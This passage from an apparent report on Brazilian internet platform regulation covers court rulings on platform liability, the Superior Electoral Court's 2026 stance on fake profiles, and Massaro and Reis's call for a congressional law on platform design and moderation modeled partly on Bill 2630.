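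The ruling was final, although when Massaro and Reis were writing, the parties could still ask the court to clarify it. In March 2026 the Superior Electoral Court reaffirmed that internet companies may be liable if they fail to remove fake profiles and illegal posts (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*).

Massaro and Reis wanted Congress to take over platform regulation from the judges, as the Supreme Federal Court had urged. They asked for a law covering how platforms are designed and how they moderate content overall, with different duties for services of different sizes. The Chamber's version of Bill 2630 had contained much of this, including risk assessments, audits and a right of appeal. The government had announced a new bill but had not published a draft by early November 2025.
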